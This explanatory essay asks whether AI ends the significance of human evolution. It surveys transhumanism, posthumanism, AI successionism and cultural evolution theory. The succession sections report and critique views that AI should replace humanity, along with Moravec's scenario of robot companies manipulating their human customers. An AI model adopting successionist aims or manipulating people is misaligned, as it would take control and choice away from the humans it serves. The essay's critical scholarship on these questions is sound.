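# Does AI end the significance of human biological evolution? Technological change, transhumanism and the succession of humanity

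## What does it mean to say that AI ends the significance of human evolution?

Biological evolution is change over generations in the inherited genetic make-up of a population. It produced the human species, and older speculation often assumed that it would also produce our successors, usually imagined as humans with larger brains. A rival view holds that technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), will produce them instead. On this view, machines and redesigned people will change too fast for genetic change to matter and will take over from humans as we know them, so humanity will have been a stage in the development of something else.

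On April 2, 2025, Elon Musk, who leads Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on his social network X: "It increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing left to do. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces the image to an August 2014 post in which Musk still hoped it was wrong. The Irish Times column *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) treats the later post as a statement of what human beings are for. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, used the same image in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and could either serve as the bootloader and fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree or find a way to merge with the machines.

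The question is old, but recent AI has made it pressing. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) listed translation, research and writing software among the tasks that AI often did better than most people. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described humanity as about to enter an era in which technology will exceed human abilities, and reported that Altman had begun to think about what comes after superintelligent AI.

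### Four claims

The bootloader image runs together four claims that need quite different evidence.

- The rate claim: technology changes people faster than genes do.
- The redundancy claim: biological evolution no longer matters to the human future.
- The succession claim: posthumans or AI systems will take humanity's place. (A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.)
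- The meaning claim: humanity then has no further point.

The rate claim is the least controversial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states a moderate version of it, that biological evolution is not currently the main cause of change in the human condition because social and technological development work on shorter timescales. This does not make biological evolution redundant, because cultural change can itself cause genetic change. Dairy farming, for example, spread as people learned it from one another, far faster than any gene could have spread. It gave an advantage to people who could digest fresh milk as adults, and that ability became common where herding was established. According to Scientific American's *The Future of Man*, almost everyone in Sweden and Denmark now has the ability, while few people in China do.

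Redundancy does not imply a successor either. The geneticist Steve Jones (2015) argued in *Is Human Evolution Over?* that natural selection needs differences in survival and reproduction, and that in the developed world these have "more or less, gone away". His argument does not involve AI. At a 2002 debate in Edinburgh, quoted in Scientific American, Jones concluded that things had simply stopped getting better or worse for the species. If that is right, people will probably stay roughly as they are.

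The argument that succession would make what people do meaningless fails in a similar way. If a Neanderthal nursed an injured companion back to health, the companion was better off, and the later spread of *Homo sapiens* across the same land did not undo that. The argument needs the further premise that what people do has a point only if their kind stays in charge or was working towards whatever replaces it. Some who expect succession do not accept this premise. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable, but he also recommended that people work towards their own local goals and look after their families.

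People can also accept the early claims without accepting the later ones. Stewart agrees that technology evolves many times faster than living things and that AI may surpass humans on almost every measure, but denies that this would give AI the right to lead. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, expects machines to overtake humans in all meaningful capabilities but thinks they are unlikely to replace us. Shapiro points out that even if machines could replace us, it does not follow that they will or should.

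### What evolution requires

The redundancy claim is partly a claim about biology, and its terms have exact meanings that popular versions tend to blur.

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the standard statement of its requirements, which comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ. The differences must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. Finally, different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin gave the example of a wolf population in which some wolves have longer legs. These wolves run faster, catch more prey and raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. Selection still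 operates in a population where every child survives to old age if some inherited variants go with larger families.

Selection and evolution are different things, and either can occur without the other. A small model shows how selection can leave a population unchanged. Take a gene with two variants, A and B, of which each individual carries two copies, one from each parent. Let p be the share of A in the population and q the share of B. Let a, b and c be the fitness (the relative number of offspring) of individuals with two copies of A, with one of each, and with two copies of B. The share of A in the next generation is then

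p′ = (ap² + bpq) / (ap² + 2bpq + cq²)

If a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.8, and A starts at a frequency of two thirds, the formula gives two thirds again in the next generation. In every generation, individuals with two copies of A leave a tenth fewer offspring than the mixed type, and those with two copies of B leave a fifth fewer. Selection is therefore strong and constant, yet the population does not evolve. If b is lowered to 0.85, A spreads until B disappears. Darwin also used selection to explain a lack of change, in plants that keep two forms of flower because the difference helps them cross with each other.

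Evolution can also happen without selection, since mutation, migration and chance change the genetic make-up of a population too. Easy travel now mixes human groups that lived apart for thousands of years, which is an evolutionary change whether or not anyone benefits. Weakening selection also has evolutionary effects. Practical Ethics' *If evolution grinds to a halt, we move on* (2008), an Oxford University blog post replying to Jones, notes that when selection weakens, variants it would have removed stay in the population and genetic variation grows. So even if Jones were right about survival and reproduction, it would follow only that selection had stopped, not that evolution had. Jones in fact expects other processes to keep shaping our genetic future.

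Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to inherited differences. It describes differences among people, so a heritability of 80 per cent for height in some country does not mean that genes supplied four fifths of each inhabitant's height. Heritability can also change even when the genes do not. The biology blog Why Evolution Is True (2021) gives the example of hair colour, whose heritability among adults has fallen because people now dye their hair.

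Both sides of this argument can misuse heritability. A low value does not show that genes have stopped mattering, as the hair-dye case makes plain, nor does a high value show that technology cannot affect a trait. Glasses, for example, correct short sight equally well whatever its heritability. Heritability does help determine how quickly a population responds to selection, so biologists include it in the equation they use to compare the speed of genetic change with the speed of other kinds of change.

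People also inherit things without genes, including religious beliefs and vast fortunes, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned skills, norms, institutions and technologies, some of which spread more than others. Culture passes between people more freely than genes do, because a person can learn from a stranger and can replace one practice with another in mid-life. Cultural changes can also lead to further changes. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes how farming allowed people to settle, how settlements then needed storage, shelter, weather forecasts and a division of labour, and how the knowledge gained in solving those problems let the settlements grow and run into new ones. Lewontin's conditions do not mention genes, so some theorists apply them to culture as well, though philosophers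 of biology dispute whether the spread of ideas satisfies them.

### Three senses of "significance"

Evolution can be significant causally, as a source of change; predictively, as something one needs to understand to forecast the future; or normatively, as a source of value or purpose in human life. AI might end its significance in one of these senses but not the others.

There is a good case that human evolution's causal significance is declining, but it is easy to overstate how far. Veitas and Weinbaum expect technology to shape future bodies more than natural evolution does, but they add that biological structures need not disappear. Bostrom, likewise, lists genetic selection and gene therapy among the new means of modifying human nature. If parents come to choose their children's genes, natural selection will have much less influence on human heredity, but heredity itself will matter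 as much as ever, and perhaps more. The claim that evolution no longer matters can therefore mean either that natural selection no longer directs human heredity or that genes no longer matter, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

Evolution can keep its predictive significance after losing its causal significance. The human taste for sugar has probably changed very little in the past few centuries, so evolution during that time has had almost no effect on modern diets. But a forecaster who didn't know about this taste, which evolved long ago, would have failed to foresee what people would eat once sugar became cheap. Forecasts about AI also depend on evolved dispositions. Shapiro predicts that people will keep improving their machines because selection made their ancestors explorers and tinkerers, and that they will refuse to be replaced because selection also gave them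 a strong wish to survive. The forecast is imprecise because Shapiro offers no measurements of either disposition and the two favour opposite outcomes. But anyone who wants to improve it will have to consider evolved human motives, and to that extent evolution still has predictive significance.

The claim about meaning depends on the normative sense of significance, and it is doubtful that evolution had much significance of that kind to lose. Practical Ethics argues that evolution is only a change in gene frequencies, which nobody truly cares about. People care about its consequences, such as health, illness and character, and they regularly put their own aims ahead of evolutionary success. Contraception is almost always a mistake if the aim is to leave descendants, but it helps people flourish. Medicine saves people whom selection would have removed, and few regret it. The post also rejects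 a duty to make way for a better "next stage", because no such stage is waiting and "better" in terms of selection means having more grandchildren.

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, reaches a related conclusion from the opposite assumption, that evolution continues at full strength. In his scenarios, unguided competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Humour, friendship and art were adaptive in the human past, but they may not remain so among digital minds competing on output. Evolution would then have enormous causal significance, but its results would be worthless, at least by human standards.

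A defender of biology can answer that evolution gave humans something of great value that machines lack. Stewart holds that more than three billion years of evolution produced a central nervous system through which humans feel pain and love, that ethics has to rest on such feeling, and that no one can manufacture or simulate it. The last claim is about what engineering can never do, but Stewart supports it mostly by describing how emotions feel in the body. Even if it is true, the value lies in the capacity to feel, and evolution matters as the only process known to have produced that capacity. Humans would still have the same capacity if they stopped evolving.

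### Three outcomes called succession

Succession means that posthumans or AI systems take over humanity's leading role or replace humanity altogether. Writers use the word for at least three futures, which differ in who survives.

The claim could refer to any of three futures. In the first, our descendants change gradually. People edit genes, add implants or move their minds into computers, and each generation differs somewhat from its parents, until no one is left whom we would recognise as human, although no one was displaced. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, are most interested in this future. In the second, ordinary humans live on under AI leadership and no longer make the most important decisions. In the third, humans go extinct and AI remains.

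Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes between humans transforming their own lineage and separate machines displacing us like an invasive species on an island. AI successionism is the view that succession by such machines would be good or should not be resisted. Torres criticizes both projects, and complains that journalists who write only about AI successionists overlook the many people in Silicon Valley who would reject that label but still want posthumans to supersede the present species.

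Writers disagree about whether coexistence could last. Torres thinks it totally implausible, because humans would serve no purpose in a world run by posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), sees no need for an AI to get rid of humanity, because people are so useful to it. Both assume that a stronger party keeps a weaker one only for its usefulness. Human conduct does not fully support this assumption, since people also protect species from which they gain nothing, as Shapiro observes. But Shapiro adds that machines might be indifferent to life, so the human example offers only limited comfort.

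The distinction affects how much an argument for succession proves. Sutton's conclusion, as he stated it to Patel, is that power will pass to digital intelligence "or augmented humans". That would be true if our great-grandchildren were healthier, cleverer and partly artificial, but also if everybody were dead. Someone could therefore accept Sutton's conclusion without knowing whether to expect human extinction.

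The word "replace" is similarly loose. On May 1, 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* finds this hard to reconcile with the 2017 post, because people who uploaded their minds would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species. Altman could reply that people who become something else have not been replaced. That reply works only if the uploaded mind is the same person as the one who was uploaded, and it doesn't cover people who decline to merge.

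## How do transhumanists, posthumanists and successionists picture what comes after humanity?

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter about what would follow humanity. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". People were already comparing technology with living things. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, credits the botanist Asa Gray with perhaps the first published comparison, in 1860. Butler was thinking of machines that reproduce, which Gray did not necessarily have in mind.

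In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life that arose after animals, as animals had arisen after plants. Usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things, because makers copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Butler found a vestigial organ in the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. It was once a broad base that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it shrank when smokers no longer needed it. Since people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, Butler concluded that we were creating our own successors.

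Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought they would live quite well, because machines would need people to feed, repair and especially build them. But he saw that this need might not last, since machines already helped to make other machines and might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, since he later used the same idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon*.

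### Rebuilt humans: Bernal and Huxley

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed a different heir to humanity, humans rebuilt by surgery. Bernal argued in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that natural evolution is so slow compared with our growing control of the environment that we can treat the human body as fixed unless we change it deliberately. Breeding and genetic alteration would also be slow, and flesh and blood would limit what they could achieve. Bernal therefore imagined people living an ordinary life for 60 to 120 years, with time for dancing, poetry and love, before surgeons moved their brains into rigid cylinders. An artificial heart and lungs would supply each brain with blood, and its nerves would connect to instruments that could detect X-rays or radio waves. Brains could later link to one another by radio to form a compound mind. This mind would outlive its members, because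 new brains would join as old ones died and the shared memories would remain.

Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". *New Man*, a short rebuttal, calls this balderdash because ordinary people could operate the same instruments as Bernal's altered humans without being wired into them. Bernal had anticipated this objection and answered that a brain in a cylinder is at least better off than a corpse, and that the unaltered body and mind would sooner or later hold people back. So far the evidence favours the critic, since astronomers use space telescopes and surgeons use robotic arms without having their nerves rewired. Bernal gave no reason to expect the unaltered body and mind to become a limit at any particular time.

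The most original part of the book is about the people who stay as they are. Bernal expected a class of scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to transform themselves while everyone else enjoyed peace and plenty. By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. He saw two obstacles to such a split, that science has to recruit talent from the whole population and that scientists feel they belong to humanity and serve it, but he thought both would weaken with time. He gave his whole scheme about an even chance. If the split happened, the altered might reduce the numbers of the unaltered, without consulting them, until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Or the altered might move into space, again without consulting the rest, and leave Earth as a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants never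 discovered they were being studied.

The biologist Julian Huxley wanted a change that would include everybody. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and defined his new word as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compared humanity to someone appointed managing director of evolution without being asked, who cannot refuse the job. His methods were mostly social, including better schools, more beautiful towns, and techniques that would let ordinary people learn spiritual peace as they learn tennis. He did not describe machines succeeding humanity or brains living outside the body. But at the end of the essay he expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago, which is harder to reconcile with "man remaining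 man". Later transhumanists have had to choose between remaining human and transcending humanity.

### Moravec's genetic takeover

The most complete argument for machine succession is in the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The argument has five steps.

1. For most of the history of life, organisms inherited almost everything through their genes.
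2. Genes built human minds, and these opened a second line of inheritance. People also receive a growing body of knowledge stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers, which has spread and changed faster since the invention of printing.
3. This culture still depends on living people, but machines do more each year to maintain and extend it.
4. Sooner or later machines will be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
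5. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and no longer needs human biology. Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, in which our DNA finds itself "out of a job".

The first three steps are mostly description, and few people would dispute them. The fourth, the condition that Butler thought remote, is very demanding. Software that writes better software would meet only part of it, because machines that reproduced without us would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. If they could do all that, culture could continue without genes. People would not necessarily disappear, since human DNA would go on building humans whether or not machines needed them. The culture that the machines passed on might also no longer be ours, because they might keep our engineering but not our songs. Calling them our "mind children" assumes that they would keep enough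 of our culture to count as our descendants.

The argument is about what carries inheritance, so it leaves the fate of people open, and Moravec described that fate in different ways. In *Mind Children*, cultural change sweeps away the human race, which is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though Moravec insists that this is not oblivion. Five years later, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described a long and comfortable retirement for biological humans. Robot industries would pay taxes, governments would lower the pension age towards birth, and only humans would vote. Engineers would write the law into the robot companies' motives so that the companies would have no wish to cheat.

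In this scheme, anyone who wanted to exceed broad human limits would give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space. There they would compete with runaway companies, and the slower people among them would probably be consumed. Moravec's protection for those who stay on Earth is weaker than it looks, because he expects the companies to understand human psychology so well that they manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers are also the voters who are supposed to keep the companies in check. In a 1995 Wired interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec described a third ending. He expected machine intelligence to eliminate humans gently and to remember us kindly as its creator.

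### Children or ourselves?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought people would turn themselves into machines, so he saw no sense in asking whether machines would replace "us". *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) starts from the limits of the body and brain. Medicine had raised average life expectancy enormously, but the longest lives still ended at about 115 years. Memory experiments suggested that people retain no more than about two bits of information a second, or some three billion bits over a century of twelve-hour days, which is less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to overcome these limits by adding devices to their brains and replacing worn parts until they had replaced every part.

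Minsky also pointed out, as Butler had not, that designers can work towards a goal and pass on improvements made during a lifetime, which Darwinian evolution cannot do with genes. He called this "unnatural selection" and thought it meant that humans were already evolving faster than before. He answered yes to the question in his title, "but they will be our children".

That answer combines two different claims. If surgeons replace a person's brain bit by bit, that person may survive (a later section discusses whether they would), but a child is a different person. Minsky moves from the first claim to the second without marking the change. Not everyone in his audiences wanted a longer life, either. When he informally polled several groups, at least three quarters of people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, though his scientist friends mostly disagreed. Minsky found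 this resignation worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous, but they may have understood what he was proposing and not wanted it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, added dates and graphs. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits him with documenting exponential growth in many technologies besides computer chips, where Gordon Moore had noticed it in 1965. Kurzweil connected these curves with the "singularity", when self-improving AI transforms the world very quickly. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The novelist Vernor Vinge concluded in 1993 that the human era would end soon after such machines appeared. Kurzweil, who adopted the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects people to merge with their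 technology, so that the resulting civilisation is still in some sense human. The curves support his claim about speed better than his claim about merging, since computers could improve just as fast without being connected to brains.

Transhumanism became an organised movement during the same years. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, and it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by the time Bostrom wrote his history. Twenty-two people wrote its founding statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), whose current text dates from 2009. They hope to overcome ageing, involuntary suffering and the limits of human thought. They favour wide personal choice about enhancement and call for urgent work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. They also advocate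 the well-being of all sentient creatures, including any future artificial intellects. The declaration names no successor to humanity, so someone could sign it and still work to prevent AI from ever taking over.

In April 1998, Bostrom announced the *Transhumanist Declaration* by email and, in the same message, revised his one-sentence definition of transhumanism. The new definition kept the familiar judgement that overcoming our biological limits is good and added a prediction that technology will dramatically transform the human condition. A person can accept either claim without the other. By then, transhumanists had dropped Huxley's condition that man should remain man. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by Humanity+, as the association was later called, looks forward to people becoming something that "human" no longer accurately describes.

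### Posthumanists who want no successor

The word "posthumanist" causes much confusion because it also refers to members of critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities that has little interest in replacing humans. Critical posthumanists reject the picture of "Man" as a rational mind that owns a body and is separate from and superior to animals and machines. When they say that we are already posthuman, they mean that this picture was never accurate.

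The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, one of the founders of posthumanism, began the book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) as a response to Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec dreamed of transferring a whole mind into a computer, which struck Hayles as a nightmare. The transfer makes sense only if a mind is a pattern of information and the body merely happens to hold it. Hayles treats this as a belief whose history can be traced from wartime engineering onwards. In an essay on artificial life, the study of evolving computer programs, Hayles examines the same habit of thought. She quotes a researcher who wanted to introduce the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium, and asks how anyone came to believe that computer code is not only alive but natural. In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti instead asks what humans owe to the animals and ecosystems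 that humanism left out.

To posthumanists, transhumanism looks old-fashioned because it keeps the Enlightenment's rational, self-directing individual and enhances him with technology. Transhumanists mostly accept this ancestry, and Bostrom traces the movement to Renaissance and Enlightenment humanism with some pride. The two sides disagree about whether a mind could leave its body behind and whether it is healthy to want that. Hayles's history doesn't settle the first question, because a belief can have odd origins and still be true. But it does show that Moravec and Minsky relied on a theory of mind that they seldom defended at length.

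### Those who welcome replacement

The best-known statement of AI successionism comes from a private argument. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought we should let digital minds take over and Musk disagreed. Musk has often told the story. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, gave a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. That falls short of saying that people should die out. These are also other people's accounts of a conversation at a party, so they are weak evidence of what Page believes today. Musk was not defending humanity as it is, since he has said that he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to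 help people merge with AI.

In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, started a public movement with similar sympathies called effective accelerationism (e/acc). He describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". According to Vox, its practical advice is to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

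Such gestures show that the slogan is popular among technology investors, but they are weaker evidence of how many investors want what Verdon wants. An investor who wants fewer rules for AI companies can use the slogan without considering what happens to humanity. Altman's message to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", is a boast about speed. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls Andreessen the movement's most influential figure and argues that the movement, which began in memes and provocations, is too chaotic to take seriously.

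In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, brought people together at the New York Academy of Sciences for a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Moravec had used the phrase in 1993. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should pass the flame on if AI could carry it further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI.

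The attendees disagreed about what should come after humanity. Sigal Samuel, who reported on the event for Vox, met transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of humanity going, and others who wanted descendants that were no longer human. A biologist hoped to have AI work out how to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and ours. He added that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company was content for nobody to survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in that sense. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

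Vox describes the successionist view as highly influential and not fringe. The guest list shows that some people at important companies are willing to hear the view, but guests came by invitation, some came to object, and their opinions are not their employers' policies. Samuel could quote only the keynote speakers by name, so readers cannot tell how senior the other guests were. Finding out how common the view is among AI researchers would require asking researchers who were not chosen for their interest in it. Faggella's joke suggests that he expects most people to reject it.

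### The camps compared

The table sets out what each camp typically holds. Individuals differ, and some belong to two camps at once.

| | Transhumanists | Critical posthumanists | Effective accelerationists | AI successionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes next? | Enhanced humans and their posthuman descendants | No heir; "Man" was always a misleading picture | Whatever is most intelligent, biological or not | AI systems |
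| Do people alive now survive into it? | Yes, if they want to and the technology arrives in time | They remain embodied and mortal | Perhaps, but this is not the aim | Not necessarily; some are content to leave only a cultural trace |
| Does it need consent? | Yes, for changes to one's own body and mind | They distrust any "we" that claims to choose for everyone | Progress should not wait for it | Most treat the successor's worth as the deciding matter |
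| What happens to those who decline? | They may stay as they are | Nobody has to upgrade | They live with what others build | They lose control of the world, and perhaps their lives |

Transhumanists have the most developed view of consent. It works well for a hearing implant or a drug that improves memory, but less well when one person's choice changes the value of another's. If most of a profession takes a drug that doubles their working speed, a colleague is free to refuse it but may lose her job. In Bernal's scenario, the majority were likewise free to remain as they were, but they ended up in a zoo. The Declaration calls for policy that respects everyone's interests and dignity, but this is more an aim than a way to achieve it. Moravec proposed exiling the enhanced, which few transhumanists would accept.

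Consent is a harder problem for succession by AI than for human enhancement, because a person who can refuse an implant cannot opt out alone from a world that machines run. Even if a large majority favoured succession, they would be giving away something that belonged partly to the minority. Successionists can rightly answer that no generation asks permission before it shapes the world its children will inherit, but earlier generations did not usually propose that people stop having children.

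*Alignment and Succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a blunter defence of those who decline. One contributor argues that people may protect themselves and their lineage without having to prove that they are the best possible use of the universe. A reply calls this self-defeating, since the argument itself seems to be one more attempt to prove that a future with humans in power is better. The reply misses part of the point, because someone can have a right to a thing without being the most deserving candidate for it, as a tenant with a lease has a right to her flat. Whether humanity has such a right is a harder question, which comes up again with the charge of speciesism.

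Another reply to successionists concerns their motives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that AI's progress and risks are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve this discomfort. This may well explain part of their appeal, and it would fit the cheerfulness of the AI researcher Samuel met. But it doesn't show that the ideas are false, just as the comfort of believing that everything will turn out fine doesn't refute that belief.

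### One bundle or several?

Scholars disagree about how far these camps belong together. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism (an early Californian form of it), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that these movements share members, money and values, descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build AI with general human abilities. Critics such as the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, reply that the acronym portrays people who often oppose one another as a conspiracy and leaves out transhumanism's left wing.

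The claim that these movements share members is well supported, in part by *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. In the 1990s the extropians' mailing list brought together Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and others who later became prominent in neighbouring movements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure among rationalists, began on a transhumanist list in 1999, at age 20.

Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics, though more loosely. Huxley was a leading British eugenicist, and in the essay that defined transhumanism he called for a population policy aimed at "quality of people, not mere quantity". Bostrom acknowledges in his history that American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, but he presents the modern movement, with its stress on individual choice, as a break with central plans for improving the human stock. Gebru and Torres would answer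 that a ranking of better and worse kinds of people can survive the change from state programmes to private choices. That is a fair worry about some transhumanist writing, but it has to be shown text by text, because the movement's eugenic origins don't prove that its writers still hold eugenic beliefs.

The acronym is much less useful as a guide to what people want from AI. *Transhumanism and AI* sorts opinion on the technology into five groups. It puts Andreessen's accelerationists in one and Bostrom and Yudkowsky in another, with those who call for AI development to slow down or stop because it might destroy us.

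## Why can culture and technology change people faster than genes do?

Most people who expect something to succeed humanity rely on the claim that technology changes people faster than genes do. Bernal and Moravec more or less took it for granted. Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, have built a theory of human evolution on it. They argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main way people inherit adaptations.

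Waring and Wood first set out the theory in a 2020 preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. It gives an equation for comparing the speeds of cultural and genetic change, divides the transition into three stages, and proposes two measures of how far it has gone. Their review of the evidence, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), omits all of these and is more cautious in places. The journal *BioScience* published the theory in 2025. The published title, as given in Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now*, no longer calls the transition "major". According to Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* (2025), the published paper still bases its argument on the speed of culture and proposes measuring the transition in people's traits and fitness.

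### The breeder's equation

Breeders of plants and animals use a simple equation to predict how far a trait will shift in one generation. Waring and Wood divide the result by the length of a generation, which turns it into a speed:

ΔZ = h²S / G

- ΔZ is the change in the average value of the trait per unit of time.
- h² is heritability. For genes, breeders count only the effects that add together, since parents pass these on most reliably. For learned traits, Waring and Wood count whatever variation people inherit by learning.
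- S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of those who pass the trait on and the average of the whole population. If people average 170 cm in height and the parents of the next generation average 171 cm (counting each parent once per child), S is 1 cm. With a heritability of 0.8, the children would average 170.8 cm.
- G is generation time. For genes it is the average time between the birth of parents and the birth of their children, roughly two to three decades. For culture it is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which can be anything from seconds to decades.

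The preprint loosely describes S as the change in a trait between generations. But the equation predicts that change, so S must have the breeders' meaning for the equation to work.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. S is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ.

| | Genetic trait | Learned trait |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability (h²) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
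| Selection differential (S) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Generation time (G) | 28 years | 1 year |
| Change per year | 0.0018 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Time to shift the average by one standard deviation | 560 years | 11 years |

The learned trait changes about 50 times faster than the genetic one. Its shorter generation time (G) makes it 28 times faster and its stronger selection makes it three times faster, while its lower heritability reduces the combined effect by two fifths. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the shorter generation time, which some cultural traits don't have. If parents taught a lullaby only to their own children, its generation time would also be about 28 years. With the other numbers unchanged, it would change less than twice as fast as the genetic trait.

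The other two terms, S and heritability, can favour either culture or genes. A potter who learns from many people tends to end up near the average, which lowers S, but she can also seek out the best potter in the district, which raises it. People make many errors when they copy, which reduces heritability, but a teacher can correct them. Waring and Wood conclude that cultural selection will be much stronger in many fields and that cultural heritability can be high in some. They do not measure these terms for any particular trait.

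The example also assumes that selection keeps acting in the same direction. Hemlines can rise and fall several times in a century and end up where they began, so rapid yearly change does not guarantee much change over a longer period.

*Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* (Cottier, 2026) describes another estimate of the long-run difference, by Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University. Perreault used range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species to estimate how much evolution mammals usually go through to occupy a given area. He used the age of each lineage, the number of species in it and the variety of their body sizes as signs of evolution. He calculated that a typical mammal lineage would have needed 88 million years to spread as widely as humans did in just under 300,000, and would have split into some 2,200 species on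 the way.

That is good evidence that something other than ordinary genetic adaptation enabled humans to spread across the world, but the calculation doesn't show what it was. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the work, thinks culture was probably a key factor. He also says the explanation could be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or a combination of them.

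### Three stages

Culture changed slowly at first. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, and Waring and Wood note in their review that early tools then stayed the same for nearly two million years. Archaeologists suspect that genes limited what early humans could learn and teach. This period is the first stage of the theory, in which natural selection slowly builds the capacity for culture and genes hold culture "on a leash", as Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson put it in 1981.

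In the second stage, genes and culture reinforce each other. Once there was enough useful knowledge to learn, people who learned well left more children, and their descendants could store even more knowledge. This feedback may explain why the human brain tripled in size, according to some models. Similarly, dairy farming gave an advantage to herders with a gene for digesting milk, and as the gene spread, dairy farming became more rewarding.

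The third stage is cultural preemption, in which a cultural fix arrives before selection can respond. For example, many people whose ancestors did not keep herds can now buy dairy products, and some of them get indigestion from dairy. In the second stage, people who could digest milk would have left more descendants, and the ability would have spread over thousands of years. Today people who lack it can take a lactase pill or buy something else, so selection has very little to act on.

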